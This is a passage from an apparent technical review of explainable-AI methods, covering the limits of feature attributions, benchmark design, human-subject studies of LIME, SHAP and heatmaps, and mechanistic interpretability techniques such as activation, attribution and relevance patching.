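Completeness requires the attribution to be 1 − 0 = 1 in each case, so it can't be used to tell the models apart. Someone who takes a positive attribution to mean "rising" will be right about 100% of rising models and 0% of falling ones. Tossing a coin gives 50% for each, which is the same total. The theorem is that no way of reading the attributions can guarantee a higher total.

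The same difficulty arises with more features. In a model that adds a separate function of each feature, SHAP and integrated gradients calculate each feature's share from its own function, so for the same shares, each function could be rising, flat or falling near the case. This argument applies only to model classes rich enough to contain all three shapes, such as neural networks with ReLUs.

The result covers common uses of attributions, such as advising applicants how to improve a score or finding out whether a model relies on a feature it shouldn't. Because it is a worst-case result, it shows only that attributions can't provide a guarantee without further knowledge of the model. They may still be informative for most trained networks.

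The theorem doesn't apply to every question or method. A complete method can still show how far the output differs from the baseline output, because its attributions add up to exactly that difference. If we know that the model is a straight line, an attribution of 1 over a distance of 2 means a slope of 0.5. The plain gradient isn't complete. It would return 0.5, 0 and −1 for the three models, which correctly describes the effect of a very small change. LIME isn't complete in general either, but its answers can still be wrong where the theorem doesn't apply.

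The most direct solution is to run the model at x = 3. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then testing it by evaluating the model repeatedly. This takes little compute for one proposed change, but far more when someone wants to search every combination of many features, which is the kind of work that attributions were supposed to save.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

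Recent work has mostly found new ways in which a test's results depend on its design. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods in deletion and insertion tests is highly sensitive to what replaces the removed pixels. The earlier example of a black ball on a white background, where the score is the background's brightness minus the ball's, shows how this can happen.

| Removed pixels become | Change in score, ball removed | Change in score, background removed |
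|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | −1 |
| White | −1 | 0 |

Integrated gradients ranks the background first with a black baseline and the ball first with a white one, so it scores best when the test uses the same colour as its baseline. A benchmark can therefore end up measuring whether the explanation and the test share a baseline.

*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids deletion by using small models with known formulas, each paired with a suitable data set. It calculates the correct attributions for each model and compares them with those each method returns. Like a unit test in software, each test checks one behaviour. But the correct attributions depend on a baseline, and when features interact, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. For example, integrated gradients and Shapley values divide it differently when a model returns the smaller of two inputs. A benchmark's designers have to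 choose one of these answers, which makes the other method appear wrong.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of faithfulness with two conditions. The attributions must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the inputs. The interventions must also be of a kind the model was trained on. According to the paper, gradients fail the first condition because people make larger changes than a gradient describes, and methods that delete inputs fail the second because the model was never trained on inputs with gaps.

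This approach trains a model to treat deletions as normal instead of repairing the test. It works well for someone building a new model, because unfamiliar inputs no longer explain the drop in output after a deletion. It doesn't help with existing classifiers, because retraining one with gaps in its inputs would produce a different model, whose explanations might not apply to the original.

Researchers have also begun to test attributions for features inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the attributions of 116 such features with the effects of "steering", which means changing a feature while the model runs. SHAP and integrated gradients gave the same scores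 for a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the features. The correlation between the size of a feature's score and the size of its effect was 0.26, which the paper calls moderate but which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The signs of the attributions were less useful for predicting the direction of the effect. SHAP's correlation with the direction was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, while the probe's weights alone reached 0.41. With a neural network in place of the linear probe, the correlation for size was 0.28, and no method significantly predicted the direction. The results for size were better when the researchers steered only the last token, which the attributions described, than when they steered every token.

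## What people learn about a model from these explanations

A program can test whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour, but only experiments with people can show whether they learn anything from it. Participants in these experiments may have to find a flaw in a classifier, predict its output, decide whether to rely on one of its predictions, or rate their satisfaction with the explanation. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, someone who knows dogs can reject a wrong breed label without learning anything about the classifier that produced it.

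### Finding a flaw

Ribeiro and colleagues report three experiments with people in *Why Should I Trust You?*. In one, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, compared the original classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism with the version trained without many of the words that did not generalise. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each worker saw the two versions' explanations side by side for six posts, with up to six words in each explanation, and chose the version they expected to work better in the real world.

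The experiment had four groups of 100 people. Each group saw explanations either from LIME or from a method that removes one word at a time, and the posts were either random or chosen by SP-LIME. People in every group were good at picking the better version, and those who saw LIME explanations of the posts chosen by SP-LIME did best. But no group saw the posts without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

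Other workers tried to repair the original version by marking words it should ignore. Ten people each saw explanations of ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person, leaving out the words that person had marked. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of those, which produced 250 classifiers in the last round. Accuracy improved on a separate set of web pages about religion, which the workers never saw. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work. Workers removed 200 words on average when SP-LIME chose the posts, compared with 157 when the posts were random, and the classifiers improved more with SP-LIME.

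For the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to predict "wolf" for any image with snow or a light background at the bottom. The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate machine learning course. They first saw ten predictions without explanations, including a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". They then saw the same ten with LIME's explanations.

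| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the same students answered the same questions twice, and no comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow anyway.

In these experiments, most people could recognise the flaw once they saw it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) set data scientists a harder task in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They planted faults in the Adult census data and gave 11 employees of a large technology company a model trained on it. Five used SHAP plots. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, so its plots show the model itself, like a nomogram.

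| Fault in the data | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Age replaced with the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |

More participants noticed two other problems. Ten doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, and eight saw that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model. On average, participants noticed fewer than three of the six problems, although any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing one. They still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

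The plots showed the fault in the age data as a spike in predicted income at 38. One participant responded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found the same pattern and took this as confirmation. The explanation described the model accurately, but neither participant questioned whether the data were correct.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those with GAM plots read them more accurately than those with SHAP plots and found the task less demanding. This supports using models that people can read directly, but the two tools explained different models, so the difference may not be due to the plots alone. Some participants saw scrambled plots, in which the least important features appeared as the most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in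 the explanations and no less willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two thirds considered the model ready for use.

Kulesza and colleagues built EluciDebug, which explains a naive Bayes text classifier to its users and lets them correct it. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites their work as evidence that people can debug a model better when they understand correctly how it behaves.

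### Predicting the output

A person who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output for new cases. Tests of this are easy to design badly, because participants can succeed without understanding the classifier. LIME's explanation includes a predicted probability, so a participant who sees it can read off the classifier's output. If the classifier is usually right, a participant can also succeed by guessing the true class.

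Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided both problems. In their forward test, participants saw 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, participants saw a case and the model's output, then predicted the output for an altered version of the case. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction, then with one. The model was right on half of the cases.

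The participants were 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics, who gave 2,166 responses. The classifiers either classified film reviews or predicted income from the Adult data. Besides LIME, Hase and Bansal tested Anchor, which gives a rule that almost guarantees the prediction; a prototype network, which shows the stored case that determined its prediction; and a method that edits the input step by step until the class changes. A fifth option combined all four. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the explanations. The results by type of data and by type of test are two breakdowns of the same responses.

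| Method | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Step-by-step edits | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes, LIME on the income data and prototypes in the counterfactual test, are statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result. The estimates are also imprecise, since the 95% interval for LIME on the income data runs from 2 to 20 points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that LIME helps with tabular data, and it doesn't rule out moderate benefits elsewhere.

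The result was probably better with tables because the same few features appear in every case, so participants can apply what they learn about age or education to the next person, whereas the words change from one review to the next. In one film review, LIME listed five words with weights below 0.04, while the surrogate's constant was 0.91. Three of these words changed in the altered review and the prediction flipped, but participants had no indication of this from the explanation. Kaur and colleagues also cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, in which people found models with few features easier to predict.

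*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate an explanation must be before it helps. The researchers simulated a classifier that labelled a wavy line "A" if it contained a certain peak and "B" if it contained a certain valley. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere made the relevant part hard to find, and a heatmap marked where to look. For some participants, the researchers moved the marked region sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. The 200 participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback, where guessing would get 50% right.

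| Overlap with the right place | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, but at 70% hardly anyone could use the heatmap. If real attributions behave similarly, improving a faithfulness score could help users a lot in one range and not at all in another. But faithfulness scores don't measure overlap in this way, so the 70% figure can't be used as a target for them.

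Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the test cases correctly. Of those 23, 12 named the right pattern afterwards. The other 11 may have found the pattern hard to put into words, or they may have learned to use the heatmaps without understanding it.

Experiments like these are expensive, so *ConSim* (2025) replaces the human participants with a language model, which receives examples and explanations and then predicts the classifier's outputs. This makes it practical to compare many explanations, but a language model may use information that a person would overlook.

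### Deciding when to rely on a prediction

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to accept or reject an image classifier's labels. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence score. Most also saw one kind of explanation: a Grad-CAM heatmap, an Extremal Perturbation heatmap (which searches for the pixels that best preserve the prediction), or the three most similar training images of the predicted class. Another group saw a heatmap that marked the most prominent object without using the classifier.

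| Shown with the label and confidence score | Everyday images (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday images, the three training images helped most, and the heatmaps did no better than a heatmap that ignored the classifier. If a classifier labels a bee-eater "lorikeet", a user who sees three training images of lorikeets can tell that their colours are different. A heatmap tends to mark the bird whether the label is right or wrong. The training images also did better with 11 machine learning researchers, who averaged 76.7% with them and 68.0% with Grad-CAM, although the groups were very small, at six and five people.

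On dog breeds, the training images and Extremal Perturbation made people significantly worse at judging whether the classifier's labels were correct. The classifier mislabelled two thirds of the images in the study, many because the researchers had altered them to fool it. Rejecting every label would therefore have been right about 67% of the time, which is better than any group did on dogs. Nguyen and colleagues report that most explanations made people more inclined to accept labels, which lowers accuracy when most labels are wrong.

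The result reversed when the researchers left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. Most labels were then correct, and people shown three training images reached 82.9% accuracy on dogs. A rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence reached 81.1%, and people shown heatmaps or only the confidence score did worse than the rule. So the same explanation can appear helpful or harmful depending on how often the classifier is wrong.

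Studies of other data also report that explanations make people more likely to accept predictions. Nguyen and colleagues write that Bansal and others found this with text, whether or not the prediction was right. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment by Chen and others on income prediction. Explanations that showed similar cases improved people's accuracy when the model was right, while feature-based explanations tended to make people rely on the model more when it was wrong.

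Showing people similar cases can also change how they judge a model's mistakes. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments, with 349 people in total, on a twin system that explained a network's reading of handwritten digits by showing similar training images. People who saw these images judged the network's mistakes to be more correct. Their trust in the network fell once its error rate exceeded 4%. In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (2021), Kenny, Ford and colleagues found that explanations affected only how people perceived errors. People who find one mistake reasonable may still be unable to predict the next, and if they are checking labels, they still have to reject the wrong one.

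### Satisfaction and conversation

Ratings are the easiest to collect but a poor substitute for the other measures. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. They found no evidence that people who gave higher ratings predicted the model better. The combination of four methods was among the best rated but produced no clear gain in accuracy. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59% of participants with perfect heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the overlap was 55% and predictions were close to guessing, 37% still agreed.

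One response to such misunderstandings is to let people ask questions. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 60 people who were not AI experts, using explanations of image classifiers from LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. A third discussed the explanations with a chatbot trained for the purpose, a third used the general model it was built from, and a third read about the explanations on their own. The group with the specialised chatbot improved most, both in understanding the explanations and in choosing the best classifier from explanations alone.

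Using a chatbot to explain attributions is promising because many of the data scientists in the survey could not say what their plots showed. But the chatbot does not make an attribution more faithful to the model, and trust in the explanations rose along with understanding. The chatbot can also give wrong answers. The researchers filtered its training conversations with a program for recognising false statements, but it was only 79.5% accurate.

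### The role of prior knowledge

These results probably differ largely because of what people already knew. A heatmap or a list of words shows which parts of the input the classifier relied on, and the reader has to judge whether they are good evidence. Nearly everyone knows that snow is not part of a wolf and that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. Few lay people know which details separate two similar breeds of dog, so a heatmap over the animal's body doesn't help them. Baer and colleagues chose abstract lines so that nobody could use such knowledge, and many participants with perfect heatmaps still performed close to chance.

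Prior knowledge can also hide a fault. One data scientist saw the scrambled SHAP plots, which attached the wrong names to the features, and still found a plausible story in them. The data scientist described a person with a college education, a full-time job and a spouse, and concluded that the high predicted income made sense.

In the experiment with the lines, the simulated classifier always followed the correct rule, so an accurate explanation of the classifier was also accurate about the task. Baer and colleagues propose varying these two kinds of accuracy separately, to see whether people notice a bad rule when the explanation describes it correctly. The husky experiment tested one such case, with a rule that was easy to recognise as bad.

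## What the methods reveal about the algorithm inside

LIME showed students that a classifier relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies, but not how it got from a snowy background to the label "wolf". A classifier that relies on snow could compare the brightness of the lower half of a photograph with a threshold, or match the photograph with stored ones. Whether an explanation method can identify which algorithm a classifier uses depends on the information the method uses.

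### The argument from equivalent programs

The main argument that these methods can't settle it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Given the same settings, LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient and integrated gradients depend only on the function from the classifier's inputs to its outputs.
2. Different algorithms can compute the same function.
3. Therefore, these methods can't show which of those algorithms a classifier uses.

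The first premise holds because LIME and SHAP use only the outputs for altered inputs, and the two gradient methods only measure how the output changes with the input. Someone who could only choose inputs and see the classifier's outputs could calculate all four, given enough time. "Settings" covers the baseline or background data, LIME's kernel and the random samples.

Two programs are guaranteed the same explanation only if they agree on every input the method tries, including impossible ones such as a child in the Titanic's crew. The path-dependent mode of TreeSHAP is an exception because it also uses counts stored inside the trees, which can differ even when the outputs match. Software can also create exceptions. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But common programs set the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so they would return a slope of 0 at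 x = 0.

The Titanic model illustrates the second premise. Each of these three programs returns the naive Bayes probability of survival for all 16 combinations of values:

| Program | Stored numbers | Steps for an adult woman in first class |
|---|---|---|
| Product of probabilities | 18 | Multiply four probabilities for survival (0.041) and four for death (0.0045), then divide 0.041 by the sum of the two |
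| Weighted sum | 9 | Add −0.74, 1.25, −0.05 and 1.74 (2.21 before rounding the terms), then convert the log-odds to a probability |
| Lookup table | 16 | Find the row "first class, adult, female" and read 0.90 |

With everyone aboard as the background, the SHAP values are the same whichever program is running, including the 22.5 percentage points for "first class". LIME's coefficients are also the same if it uses the same samples for each program.

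The programs do differ in how they respond to edits. Removing the first-class term from the weighted sum lowers the woman's probability from 90% to 72% and a first-class man's from 47% to 20%, whereas changing her row in the lookup table affects nobody else. Anyone who wants to correct the model needs to know which program it is, and the SHAP values don't show this.

Two separately trained networks rarely compute exactly the same function, so their attributions usually differ. These differences could be evidence about the networks' algorithms, but only given an assumption about which algorithms are likely to produce which outputs, and the attributions can't supply that assumption.

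### Why invariance can be a virtue

Sundararajan and colleagues require that networks computing the same function get the same attributions, a property called implementation invariance. They argue that attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the input features, a definition that doesn't refer to the implementation. They add that training from different starting points can produce different weights that compute the same function, and that explanations shouldn't vary with the starting point. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(2x)/2 = ReLU(x).

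Gradients satisfy the condition because the chain rule gives the same slope whether a program computes the output directly or through intermediate steps. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT replace slopes with differences over larger steps, for which the chain rule doesn't always hold. Sundararajan and colleagues try to show this with a formula, but the formula is wrong because its intermediate terms cancel and leave both sides equal. Their example of two equivalent networks with different LRP values is still sound.

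*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* gives another reason for the condition, which is that attributions might otherwise carry information about a network's architecture. Someone studying how the network works would want this information.

The condition suits people affected by a decision. If two lenders' programs would make the same decision about every possible applicant, a refused applicant should get the same explanation from both. It also suits a developer who wants to know whether a classifier for cancer scans relies on the hospital's name. It does not suit someone who wants to repair part of a program. The answer is less obvious for someone who wants to predict behaviour on untested inputs. The function determines those outputs, but people can observe only a sample of them, and knowing the algorithm can help them predict the rest. Sundararajan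 and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not address "the logic employed by the network".

### Methods that read internal parts

LRP and Grad-CAM can give different results for equivalent networks. In the earlier example, the LRP values differed because the two networks subtract 1 at different stages. But a reader can't tell from the second network's values alone, 2 and −1, when the subtraction happens, because LRP reduces the calculation to one number per input.

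Grad-CAM can also respond to internal differences that don't matter. In the earlier example with two feature maps, suppose a programmer adds 4 to every value of map 1 and cancels the addition in the next layer. The gradients and predictions stay the same. Map 1 has a weight of 0.5, so the weighted sum rises by 2 at every position:

| Position | Original Grad-CAM value | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|
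| Top left | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1.2 |

Two previously blank regions are now visible, although the network classifies every image as before. This supports Sundararajan and colleagues' concern about explanations that depend on unimportant details.

Drawings of naive Bayes and k-NN show a procedure. A nomogram for naive Bayes gives the terms and the rule for combining them, and a list of neighbours for k-NN gives the distances and the votes. However, a nomogram can't prove that a program follows the procedure it shows, because a program that multiplies probabilities has the same nomogram as one that adds log-odds. We know the program's steps because somebody wrote them. A neural network's designer writes the architecture and the training procedure, but training produces the weights and, with them, most of the structure that needs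 explaining.

### The dispute over mechanistic explanation

A mechanistic explanation in the narrow sense must describe the parts of a system and how they are organised. An explanation that is identical for three equivalent but differently organised programs can't describe how any of them is organised, so it isn't mechanistic in this sense. Researchers still disagree about whether such explanations help to find the mechanism, and about how often anyone needs to find it.

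Rabiza divides the search for a mechanism into decomposition, localisation and recomposition. For a network that recognises faces, decomposition might divide the task into detecting eyes, ears and noses. Localisation would find the parts of the network that perform each operation, and recomposition would assemble them into a model that explains the whole. Rabiza thinks saliency methods can help with decomposition by showing what different layers respond to, but wants researchers to confirm the results by intervening on the network. This is a reasonable use for a map of what an internal unit detects, but an ordinary map for the final class helps much less because it doesn't show what the units do.

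In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) criticise what they call a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers match a separate explanation method to each situation. They accept that LIME helps people choose between classifiers, but argue that neither LIME nor counterfactual explanations show how a network's internal structure turns inputs into outputs, or how the network will behave in new contexts. They want researchers to study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by finding its working parts and how they act together. They concede that this may take much more time and labour.

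CLIP is a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Marking the label as important doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers later found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and written text, which makes the mistake easy to understand and to predict for other objects.

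The example is persuasive, although a saliency map would also have been useful. Once a map had highlighted the label in one photograph, a tester could have tried labels on other objects. But knowing about the neurons gives a reason to expect the problem before anyone has seen it. This matters most when exhaustive testing is impossible, as with an airport weapons scanner, Kästner and Crook's example of a dangerous use.

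*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares surrogates such as LIME's to scientific models. Newtonian physics is good enough for much everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers can use it safely because they know where it fails. Experts who know a surrogate's limits can similarly use it to answer "what if" questions, but it can mislead a lay person who is given it as an account of how the classifier works.

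The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished between the properties a model shares with its subject, those it doesn't share, and those nobody knows to be shared or not. In the two-feature example, LIME's surrogate matches the classifier's outputs to within 0.04, but it doesn't share the interaction between the features. Nobody knows whether anything inside the classifier corresponds to the coefficient of 0.43.

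Mittelstadt and colleagues also explain why one weight per feature can be a poor summary, with an example in which no single weight for "wings" describes a person's judgements. Someone who believes that an insect with six legs and four wings is a bee won't change their mind if told it has three wings, since it has probably lost one. Two wings would suggest a fly, and only eight legs and no wings would suggest a spider.

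In 2019, Cynthia Rudin drew a more radical conclusion and recommended that high-stakes decisions use models that people can interpret from the start. Kästner and Crook quote her objection that explanation methods "do not provide enough detail to understand what the black box is doing". With an interpretable model, people can read the procedure itself, which avoids the problem of equivalent programs. Her argument is strong for tables with a few features, where a nomogram can show the whole model. Her recommendation is harder to follow for photographs, because no one can read a separate term for each of 150,000 colour values. A readable model can also be wrong, as the naive Bayes model was about the Titanic's crew.

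The best defence of input-output explanations is that many questions concern only inputs and outputs. Mittelstadt and colleagues list some that people affected by a decision may ask, such as whether the system treats them fairly and what they could do differently next time. The answers are the same for every program that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues also aim to understand a network's input-output behaviour, so that people can improve it. Such explanations can also be causal. Changing the entry "female" to "male" causes the Titanic model to return a lower probability, just as heating a balloon causes it to expand, even if nobody describes the molecules. The defence fails only when someone presents the scores as a description of the steps the model follows.

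### Replacing a value inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability researchers test what a model's internal parts do by changing them. In activation patching, they choose two inputs, usually called "clean" and "corrupted", that differ in one detail. They run the model on the corrupted input but replace one internal value, or activation, with its value from the clean run. If the output moves towards the clean output, the activation carries information about that detail.

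This test can distinguish the three Titanic programs. The clean input is an adult woman in first class, with a probability of 90%, and the corrupted input is an adult woman in the crew, with a probability of 63%.

| Program | Internal value replaced | Crew woman's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Share of survivors with her status (0.30 becomes 0.29) | 62% |
| Product | Share of the dead with her status (0.45 becomes 0.08) | 90% |
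| Weighted sum | Term for her status (−0.42 becomes 1.25) | 90% |
| Lookup table | None, because the program reads the answer directly | – |

In the product, the difference between first class and crew comes almost entirely from the deaths. The weighted sum has only one number for status, so the difference can't be divided this way.

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda explains the procedure using GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer should be "John". The output is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

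Patching the information at each word, layer by layer, shows where the model stores who gave the bag. In early layers this information is at the giver's name. Around layers 7 and 8 it moves to the last word of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

Nanda warns that this result doesn't show what the model calculates with the information. The model might pass on the fact that "John" appears twice, or it might pass on the name "John" and then choose a different name. Both algorithms fit the patching result, so researchers need further experiments to tell which one the model uses. This is the problem of equivalent programs on a smaller scale, since a patch also treats everything after the replaced value as a function from inputs to outputs. Path patching narrows the possibilities further. As *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes it, the researcher changes what travels along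 one path and leaves the rest of the network alone, which shows how components affect one another.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every activation it tests. Nanda's attribution patching estimates all the effects at once with a gradient:

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂M/∂a

Here a is the activation, M is the output being measured, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. For an activation with many numbers, the program multiplies each difference by its own gradient and adds the results. This is the same idea as gradient times input, applied inside the network with the corrupted value as the baseline.

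The whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that for GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, and a prompt of 100 tokens, it is about 30,000 times faster than separately patching every attention head at every position. (An attention head is one of several units in a layer that perform the attention step in parallel.)

The small network used earlier to test guided backpropagation shows when the estimate works. Its output is ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), and the activation to patch is h = ReLU(x₁). The clean input is x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, which gives h = 3 and an output of 1. The corrupted inputs change only x₁:

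| Corrupted x₁ | Change in h | Gradient at the corrupted input | Attribution patching | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When x₁ is 0, the outer ReLU is off, so the gradient is zero and the estimate misses an activation that determines the output. Averaging the gradient as h rises from 0 to 3 fixes this. The slope is 0 up to h = 2 and 1 after that, so the average is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct effect of 1. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes EAP-IG, which applies this idea from integrated gradients to the connections between components by averaging gradients along a line between the two inputs.

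Nanda recommends attribution patching for finding candidates, which researchers should then test directly. For this purpose, missing an important component is worse than including an unimportant one, because researchers may never examine the components they missed. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two types of failure that cause such misses.

### How well the estimates match direct intervention

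In an early comparison of the two methods on connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the measured effects.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 Small, where attention head L4H11 helps the model detect repeated names. Replacing the head's output directly has an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest among the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174, which ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who tested only the top 20 candidates would miss it.

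Their correction adds a term for curvature, i.e. how the gradient itself changes as the activation changes:

corrected effect = δ · ∂M/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. For L4H11, the extra term is 0.230, which raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The ratio of the extra term to the first estimate, 1.32, is also a sign that the estimate is unreliable. Zhang and Wang recommend correcting components with a ratio above 0.3.

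They traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. Earlier corrections had used the curvature of the component itself, which was almost unrelated to the curvature of the whole network. When the change in an activation is large, even a correction based on the right curvature can overshoot, so they also divided the change into smaller steps and corrected each one.

The table shows results for five of the 14 tested combinations of model and task. The error is the average mistake on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

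| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4 | 0.6 | – |
| GPT-2, who receives the object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, who receives the object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The correction works very well for some tasks, but on factual recall it leaves most of the error for every model tested. The warning ratio is also imprecise. On Pythia-410M, it flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of those it flagged had errors that large.

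Attribution patching can rank components well even when its estimates have large errors. On the task about who receives the object, it found 19 of the 20 most important heads in GPT-2 Small. It is therefore more reliable for narrowing down which components to examine than for measuring how much each one matters.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses direct interventions to correct attribution patching's estimates of each component's effect. For a single prompt, the estimates for many components err in the same direction, so the method measures a small sample exactly and adds the sample's median error to all the estimates it hasn't checked. It spends the rest of its measurement budget on the components with the largest estimated effects. On models with up to 32 billion parameters, this reduced the error by up to 26% compared with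 spending the whole budget on the largest estimates.

The gains were larger for averages over many prompts, because a component's error tends to recur. On factual recall, the kind of task where the curvature correction helped least, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error of average effects by 75% to 79%. This result isn't directly comparable with the curvature correction's, which concerns single prompts. Zhang, Zheng and Wang also caution that accurate estimates for separate components don't guarantee that a group of them will reproduce the behaviour.

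### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This takes the same amount of computation, but the backward pass treats some changing quantities as constants.

For example, many language models use the activation function x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. At x = 1, the function's value is 0.84 and its slope is 1.08. If a patch changes x from 1 to 0, the true effect is −0.84, but the gradient predicts −1.08. Relevance patching treats Φ(x) as fixed at 0.84 and predicts −0.84, which is exact. For patches to other values, its prediction is only approximate.

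Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 prompts like the one about John and Mary. They patched the outputs of attention layers, the outputs of MLPs (small networks that process each token separately) and the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output). The table shows correlations for four of the eight models. Each cell lists attribution patching first, then relevance patching.

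| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

Relevance patching did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models. But its correlations were clearly lower for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so the excellent results for GPT-2 may not carry over to today's much larger models. A high correlation also doesn't mean the estimates are the right size, because estimates that were all double the true values would still correlate perfectly.

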